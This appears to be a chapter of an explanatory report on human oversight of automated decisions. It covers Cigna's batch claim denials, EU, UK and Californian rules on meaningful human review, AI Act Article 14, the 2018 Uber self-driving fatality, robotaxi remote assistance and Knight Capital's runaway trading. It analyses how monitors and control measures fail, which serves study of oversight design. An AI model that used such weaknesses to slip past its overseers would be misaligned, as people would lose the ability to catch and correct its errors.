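The best-known US dispute about nominal review concerns doctors at the health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, describes a Cigna program called PxDx. The program checked whether the tests and treatments on each claim were ones Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not, it passed the claim to a Cigna doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

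At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Even the 1.2-second average overstates the review each patient gets, because a doctor who signs denials in a batch does not spend that time looking at each file and may not open any of them.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, that sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, since the patients had already had the treatment. That affects how serious the harm was, although a patient whose insurer won't pay may still get the bill. It does not address whether the doctors used any medical judgement.

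Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that they were owed a doctor's individual judgement on whether their treatment was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let the others proceed, without deciding whether those were true.

| | Uber's risk team | Cigna's doctors |
|---|---|---|
| What they knew | The fraud flag and internal protocols; Uber did not show that they knew more | That the codes did not match; by ProPublica's account, not what was in the patient's file |
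| What they could change | On paper, whether the driver lost the account | On paper, whether Cigna paid the claim |
| Time for each case | Not known | 1.2 seconds on average |

Both groups were approvers, but Cigna's doctors are in one way the harder case for the law. They had medical degrees and the power to refuse a denial, so they would pass a test of authority and competence alone.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

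Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

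Humans can therefore have two different roles under Article 22. If an approver takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. A person who intervenes at the applicant's request is usually a delayed observer, because the bank has already refused the loan.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected the idea that a single click by a person is enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. They said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors would probably have failed on the last point if they had been in Europe.

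The Dutch authority went a little further in draft guidance of March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, notes that staff may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It gives the example of Durham police in England, whose officers frequently followed a program that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, although the decision was theirs. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, but it offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

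The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result by different reasoning in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

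The Amsterdam court looked at what the reviewers did, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the score carries. Suppose a loan officer reads every file for ten minutes, can overrule the score, and agrees with it 98% of the time. She would very likely count as a genuine reviewer in Amsterdam. A court applying SCHUFA could still find that the bank draws strongly on the score, because a poor score nearly always leads to a refusal. It would first have to establish whether she agrees because of the score or reaches the same answer independently, which can't be determined from the agreement rate.

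Chiodo and colleagues propose a more formal test of whether a person's part in a process is real. She must be asked for input, and different answers must be able to lead to different outputs. The power to halt the process does not count. Excluding that power is too strict for the Uber drivers' case, because a reviewer who could only halt a deactivation could still have let the driver keep his account, which is all he wanted. But the test would expose a sham in which a company asks its reviewers many questions and none of the answers can change the result.

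### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

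The British test sounds stricter than "solely", but whether a decision meets it matters less, because the Act keeps a general restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company may otherwise automate significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. A British lender that is unsure whether its loan officers are involved enough to meet the test can therefore treat its refusals as automated and offer these safeguards. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

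The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, described such involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote under the old Article 22. It said that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account. It also said that they need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The Act's new wording is close enough that the guidance remains a sensible starting point.

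California's privacy regulator sets out the most specific test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and education. A business falls outside them if a person does the following:

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
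- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They then have to notify people, explain how the technology works if asked, and in many cases let them opt out.

The second condition matters most. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds may understand what a code mismatch means and have the authority to pay the claim, but she has not analysed any other information. (Cigna is only an illustration, since other laws govern most health-insurance data.) The condition is also fairly easy to audit. A business can record whether a reviewer opened the application and how long she spent on it, although an open file doesn't prove that she read it.

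An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The regulator dropped this wording after businesses objected. The final version doesn't cover a bank's lending decision if a loan officer analyses the file and then follows the score, even if the score mattered most. Under SCHUFA, the same decision might well fall within Article 22.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

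Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring, recruitment and dismissal. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

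These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | What the person must have or do | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and more than a symbolic role | The decision is not solely automated, unless an earlier score was itself the decision | May 2018 |
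| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply | February 2026 |
| California's rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | January 2027 for compliance |
| AI Act Article 14 | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | The system remains high-risk and subject to the Act's other duties | December 2027 |

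Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can exempt some of the most likely uses (policing, migration, border control and asylum) where it considers the rule disproportionate.

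The word "separately" matters for the same reason that two radiologists have to read a scan independently. A second verifier adds little if she sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match, or if the same "97% similar" on the screen sways them both. Uber also had two people on each case. The rule doesn't apply to faces that the system fails to match, since no one is asked to verify those.

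### Does Article 14 protect people better than Article 22?

The test in Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is whether a human was in the decision chain, and a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything meets it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared for the job and able to intervene. Baum and Laux argue that a well-run system with a real-time monitor could therefore protect people more than one with an approver who never reads the file.

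The incentives support this argument. Under Article 22 and the British and Californian rules, a company can avoid some obligations by using a human reviewer, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest reviewer who counts. Under Article 14, adding people does not release the company from any obligation. The duty also begins at the design stage, before anyone has lost an account, whereas the Uber drivers had to wait for a court to examine the reviews.

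But courts and regulators no longer apply Article 22 as loosely as its wording allows. The Amsterdam court and the authorities' guidelines both required more than a human's presence. Baum and Laux limit their claim to the wording, so the ruling doesn't refute them, but it leaves a smaller gap between the two articles than their comparison suggests.

Article 22 is also stronger in some respects, because it gives rights to the person affected, who can go to court and demand that someone review her case. Article 14 imposes duties on companies, and regulators enforce them. A driver could complain to a regulator about poor oversight and, under another article of the Act, ask for an explanation of the decision, but he could not use Article 14 to make Uber reconsider it.

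Article 14 also does not require anyone to look at each decision. For the fraud suspensions behind the 2026 fine, software that suspended drivers by default might satisfy Article 14 if a trained monitor watched and could reverse any suspension, even though she could miss a particular driver among hundreds. Article 22 would forbid the same suspension unless an exception applied, so it better protects a driver whose case nobody looked at. Article 14 would have done more for the drivers whose cases went to Krakow, because it would have required the company to prepare its reviewers in advance.

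"Effective" also has no agreed threshold. Baum and Laux acknowledge this and say that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Until regulators or courts set a standard, a company can claim that its oversight is effective without having to show what share of errors the overseers catch. Both articles will apply to many of the same systems from December 2027, so it is not a matter of choosing between them.

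The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than either article for drivers and couriers. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or end a worker's account, and it protects overseers from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the software. This protection addresses the fear that the EDPS describes, which a legal power to overrule the software does not remove.

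### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

All of these tests assume that a competent person with authority will use that authority when the system is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption for discrimination in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Its researchers had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

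The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's advice. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. When they used the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own biases still influenced their decisions.

The professionals knew the work and were free to reject the advice, so on paper they had the competence and authority that most of the legal tests require. But they may have lacked the necessary information, because a system's bias may show up only across many applications, as it did at the bank that refused women slightly more often.

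The follow-up interviews suggest a second explanation. Participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Sterz and colleagues would call this a problem of intentions, and none of the legal tests covers it. Article 14 can require that an overseer be trained and able to reverse a decision, but she may still think that letting the decision stand is better for her employer. Guidance from the employer could change that, or a rule that counts justified overrides in her favour.

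This was an experiment, and a loan officer who sees the applicant in person and has targets to meet may behave differently. The finding about the fair system has a clearer practical use, because it suggests a company will reduce discrimination more by correcting the system than by asking staff to correct its advice case by case.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can answer doubts about a risk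 score by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision, and when the score does harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

Some of the evidence for the first flaw comes from Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen, which Baum and Laux cite. People formally made the decisions in these experiments, but algorithmic risk scores changed what they decided and in some cases made their decisions less accurate or less fair.

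Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, an approach he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision, and show with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move much of the responsibility from the official who handles the case to the people who decide whether to buy the system.

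The general claim that people "cannot" oversee algorithms is too strong. When British mammogram readers worked without the software, they caught most of the cancers it had missed, but they caught far fewer when they could see its output. This suggests that how the review is arranged matters at least as much as the person doing it. On balance, this supports Green's proposal, because if performance depends so heavily on the arrangement, an agency has more reason to test its own before relying on it.

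In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies don't trust their officials either, so they create institutions to limit and check them. Laux proposes doing the same with overseers, who would have to justify their decisions, make some of them collectively, serve for limited periods, and answer to courts. Green, by contrast, would not let an agency rely on an overseer until the agency had shown that she helps.

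Proof that oversight works, given before a system is used, may not hold later. The agency tests the system as it is at the time, with reviewers who know that someone is watching. The system may then get worse, as the heart-sound classifier did in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, or the reviewers may get used to it. Laux's limited mandates partly address this, because an approval that lapses after two years would force the agency to look again. A strict burden of proof could also keep out an algorithm that is flawed but fairer than the officials it would assist. Green's rule avoids this only if the agency may compare the algorithm with the officials' existing record, rather than with a standard that neither could meet.

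Green wrote about governments, but a company like Cigna could easily have collected the evidence he asks for by planting claims that should be paid in the batches, just as an armed force could plant false targets.

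## Safety drivers and remote operators of self-driving cars

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over if the software makes a mistake. In principle she is well placed to oversee it, because she has training, a clear view of the road and full authority to overrule it by touching the brake. As a real-time monitor, she may have only two or three seconds to act in traffic.

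On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, had been looking down. Separate instruments recorded what the software did and the driver's eyes, so investigators could compare the two almost moment by moment.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

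| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other" (unknown object), not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
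| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; too late to steer round; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
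| 0.02 | Operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed from 44 mph only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere, since its operators routinely encountered them and its training course used motorised dummies to imitate them.

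By the time the software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path, avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². In such cases, Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which it called "action suppression", for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The operator was not alerted when the pause began. Uber added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

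### How much time a monitor needs

A driver who sees a hazard travels some distance before she reacts, and then some more while the car brakes:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 17.9 m/s (40 mph), a car with a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop, of which 26.9 metres pass before braking begins and 22.9 metres during braking. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.8 seconds.

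The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away, too late for any driver to use it. An alert at the start of the one-second pause would also have been too late, because 1.2 seconds is less than the reaction time alone. Uber's design relied on the operator to handle the emergency, which could only work if she had already noticed it herself.

An attentive operator probably would have prevented the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the point of collision, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that the operator could still have stopped if she had braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That estimate looks cautious, since the formula above gives her about 2.7 seconds, because a braking car covers less ground in a given time than one at full speed. The NTSB put the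 time available at two to four seconds, allowing for the chance of seeing Herzberg earlier.

The Volvo's own emergency braking needed less time to react than a person would. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. It would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was enough to avoid her because it gave her time to get out of the car's way. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with similar results.

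### The operator's failure and Uber's choices

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous circuit. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

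Uber's choices made her the last safeguard. It had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more test cars. The second operator's job had been to take notes on a laptop, but the NTSB thought that a colleague in the passenger seat could also spot a hazard and remind the driver of her duties. Removing either safeguard might have been tolerable if the others had been reliable, but Uber removed both while relying on software that it expected to make mistakes.

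Uber could also check whether its operators were watching the road, because each car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. There is no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times.

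The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. This order is defensible because an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. But Uber's choices matter more for preventing future crashes, because a different operator would have had the same dull job and the same missing safeguards.

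When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second pause before braking and left Volvo's automatic braking system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

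### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement.

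Attention fading over time does not by itself explain the Tempe crash. The operator was already streaming a programme before the car reached a public road, so she had not watched the road for half an hour and then lost focus. NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system too little because it seldom fails. Research in air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer.

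A driver who looks away also loses situation awareness, her understanding of what is around the car, what it means and what is about to happen. She cannot recover this at a glance. When she looks up, she must first work out what she is seeing, while a driver who has been following the road already knows that someone is crossing and roughly where that person will be in two seconds. In Tempe, the operator turned the wheel about a second after looking up, which was quick but still too late.

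In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem gets worse as machines improve. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator must step in when something unusual happens, but she is less skilled at the task because she practices it less. She must also watch for rare faults, which people cannot do for long. Bainbridge noted that an alarm could detect the faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

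Uber's car had most of the ironies Bainbridge described. Its software handled the easy driving and left emergencies to the operator, and its alarm was useless in this emergency. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator may have minutes to diagnose a fault. The operator of a car has less to diagnose but also far less time.

### Was the operator a "moral crumple zone"?

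The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system over which they had only limited control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

The prosecutions seem to fit this pattern. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody who had decided to switch off the automatic emergency braking, add the pause or remove the second operator was charged.

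However, the operator breached a clear duty that she could have met. Her job was to watch the road, she had three weeks of training for it, and Arizona law forbade drivers to watch video at the wheel. She could have overruled the software instantly. Unlike the Patriot crew, who had little to go on beyond their system's classification, she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. Punishing her would have been plainly unjust if she had been watching the road and had failed to respond to a 0.2-second warning.

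Elish's idea therefore fits this case better as a criticism of blaming only the operator than as a claim that she was blamed for something she could not control. Eighteen colleagues had already broken the same rule, so Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would not watch the road, yet it had built a system that depended on them. The operator can be guilty of neglecting the road while the company is responsible for having no backup when she did. Prosecuting only her may discourage other operators from using their phones, but it gives other companies little reason to keep their automatic brakes on.

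### From watching the road to answering questions

Commercial robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, people in distant offices help, which the industry calls remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this practice in February 2026. Aurora (2026) and the six others all replied that the software normally does the driving and that staff respond to requests.

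| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does without an answer or a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Keeps driving and often resolves the question itself; pulls over if it cannot keep a stable connection |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Moves to or stays in a safe position and stops |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's usual behaviour | Not stated |
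| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not stated |

Waymo, the largest of these robotaxi services, gives the clearest account of staffing. Its *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a specialist team handles collisions and other complex events. The fleet gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each ride gets at most about 1 minute 45 seconds of an agent's time, including time spent waiting for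 requests. That would be far too little for continuous watching, and Waymo's letter confirms that agents do not passively monitor cars.

The same letter puts the average time between a request and an answer at "a matter of seconds". Most of this is presumably the time a person takes to read the scene and reply, because the median one-way network delay is only 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 40 mph a car travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but nearly 90 metres in five seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, emphasises network delays, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds to 500 at worst. Such delays would matter greatly to someone steering the car, but half a second is small beside the time someone answering a question needs to understand the picture. In either case the help would come too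 late for an emergency like the one in Tempe, and Waymo does not use its agents to avoid collisions.

Answering a car's questions should suit people better than watching a road where nothing happens, but remote agents can still lack situation awareness. An agent receives a request from a car she has not been following, has a few seconds to understand the scene, and then returns to a pool to await the next car. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. If it gave speed too much weight, it would reward them for examining the scene less carefully.

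None of the seven companies told Markey how often their staff intervene. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. Waymo reported that its rate of requests per mile had fallen substantially, but gave no figure. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedure, but an agent can follow the procedure and still give a wrong answer, and Waymo has not published how often that happens.

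### When remote help fails

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?". The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

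The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey treats the Austin case as evidence against that and asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is weak evidence against using overseas staff, but stronger evidence that the safeguard has limits. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait. But the software requested help with the bus because it was uncertain whether the signals were on, so it was poorly placed to reject the agent's answer. Waymo could send such questions to two agents separately, or have the car stay put whenever a wrong "no" could endanger a child, though this would cause some needless waiting.

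A second weakness is that many cars may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff and groups of cars stood motionless at junctions (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). One agent for every 43 cars may be enough when requests arrive at random, but if 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Zoox plans for this by making fewer cars available when its staff are stretched.

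Remote operators' advice is sometimes not enough to free a stuck car. In August 2025 a Waymo car got stuck in traffic slowed by a fire near Redwood City, California, and remote assistance could not get it moving. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) counts at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo car. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, objected that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Tesla's low-speed remote driving is meant for such cases. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

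The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance of self-driving cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Senator Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate the practice. His office also announced a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delays and reporting.

### Monitors, approvers or advisers?

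Most remote staff are advisers rather than approvers or monitors. Waymo's agents are not monitors, because they don't watch a car for mistakes. They usually aren't approvers either, because the software resolves most of its requests for help before an agent responds, and it can reject the response. Zoox describes its staff as monitoring the fleet, but they too get involved with a particular car only when its software requests help.

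A remote agent's role can change within a single trip. When a Motional car stops, proposes a plan and waits for the agent's approval, the agent is the approver of that manoeuvre, although the software makes a final safety check. The agent in Austin was nominally an adviser, but the car stayed behind the bus until the agent answered, so the role was close to that of an approver in practice. A Tesla employee who moves a car at 8 mph is driving it. The NTSB found that a remote agent called the emergency services and directed a Waymo car to the kerb after it struck a student in Santa Monica. That agent was a delayed observer of the collision.

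None of these people does the job that the Tempe operator neglected. The software now has to detect when it needs help, and the engineers who decide when it should request help are policy-setters. Software that requests help too readily can overwhelm the staff, who may never learn of a problem it fails to detect. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over their handling of closed motorway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic, after California had banned them from its motorways. One car had tried to drive past a moving police roadblock, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A safety driver who was watching would have seen the police cars whether or not the software requested help.

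## Limits set in advance for trading algorithms and language models

Waymo's engineers decide in advance when a car should request help, and the software applies their decision without them. Firms that trade shares by computer rely even more on policy-setters, because their software can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. The policy-setter sets a limit on how much the software may buy or sell, and a program should block any order that exceeds it.

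### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trades. Its automated trading software did not use machine learning, but the incident is relevant to AI because the software acted much faster than Knight's staff could work out what was wrong with it. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

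Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was designed to stop when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code that used the same on-off setting, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure for a second person to check the work.

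When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others.

Knight's unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the trading almost at once. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build them.

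Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions were coming from.

From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system had sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had followed up the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

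The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. They could intervene but did not know the cause, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Slow human reactions therefore explain only part of the loss. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect a router, and someone with clear instructions to do so before looking for the cause could have prevented most of the damage. But Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a one-minute response would have been expensive, and only an automatic limit could have acted in the first few seconds.

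An SEC rule already required such limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The EU's deadlines for people and machines

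The European Union's rules on automated trading divide the work by how quickly it has to happen. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to do the following:

| When | What the firm must do | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before an algorithm goes live | Authorise it, and limit its orders, its positions and the number of securities and exchanges | Policy-setters |
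| Before each order leaves | Block orders with an unusual price, value or size, and limit the number of messages | Software that applies the limits |
| Within five seconds of unexpected trading | Generate an alert | Software that alerts real-time monitors |
| Immediately, in an emergency | Cancel any or all orders that have not yet been executed | Staff with access to the "kill functionality" |
| Continuously after trades | Check the firm's exposure and compare its records with those of the exchanges | Traders and the risk control function |
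| By the next trading day | Generate alerts about possible market manipulation | Surveillance software and delayed observers |
| Every year | Assess the algorithms and controls, and test them under twice the recent peak load | Risk managers, with a check by internal auditors |

One of the automatic controls would have suited Knight's problem very well. It requires the system to disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated member of staff decides to switch it back on.

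The five-second deadline applies to the alert, while staff must respond "as soon as possible". At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds. Real-time monitoring therefore cannot replace the automatic limits, though it may catch problems they do not cover. The regulation requires monitoring by both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader. This gives the risk function some independence, which matters because a trader may be reluctant to shut down a profitable strategy.

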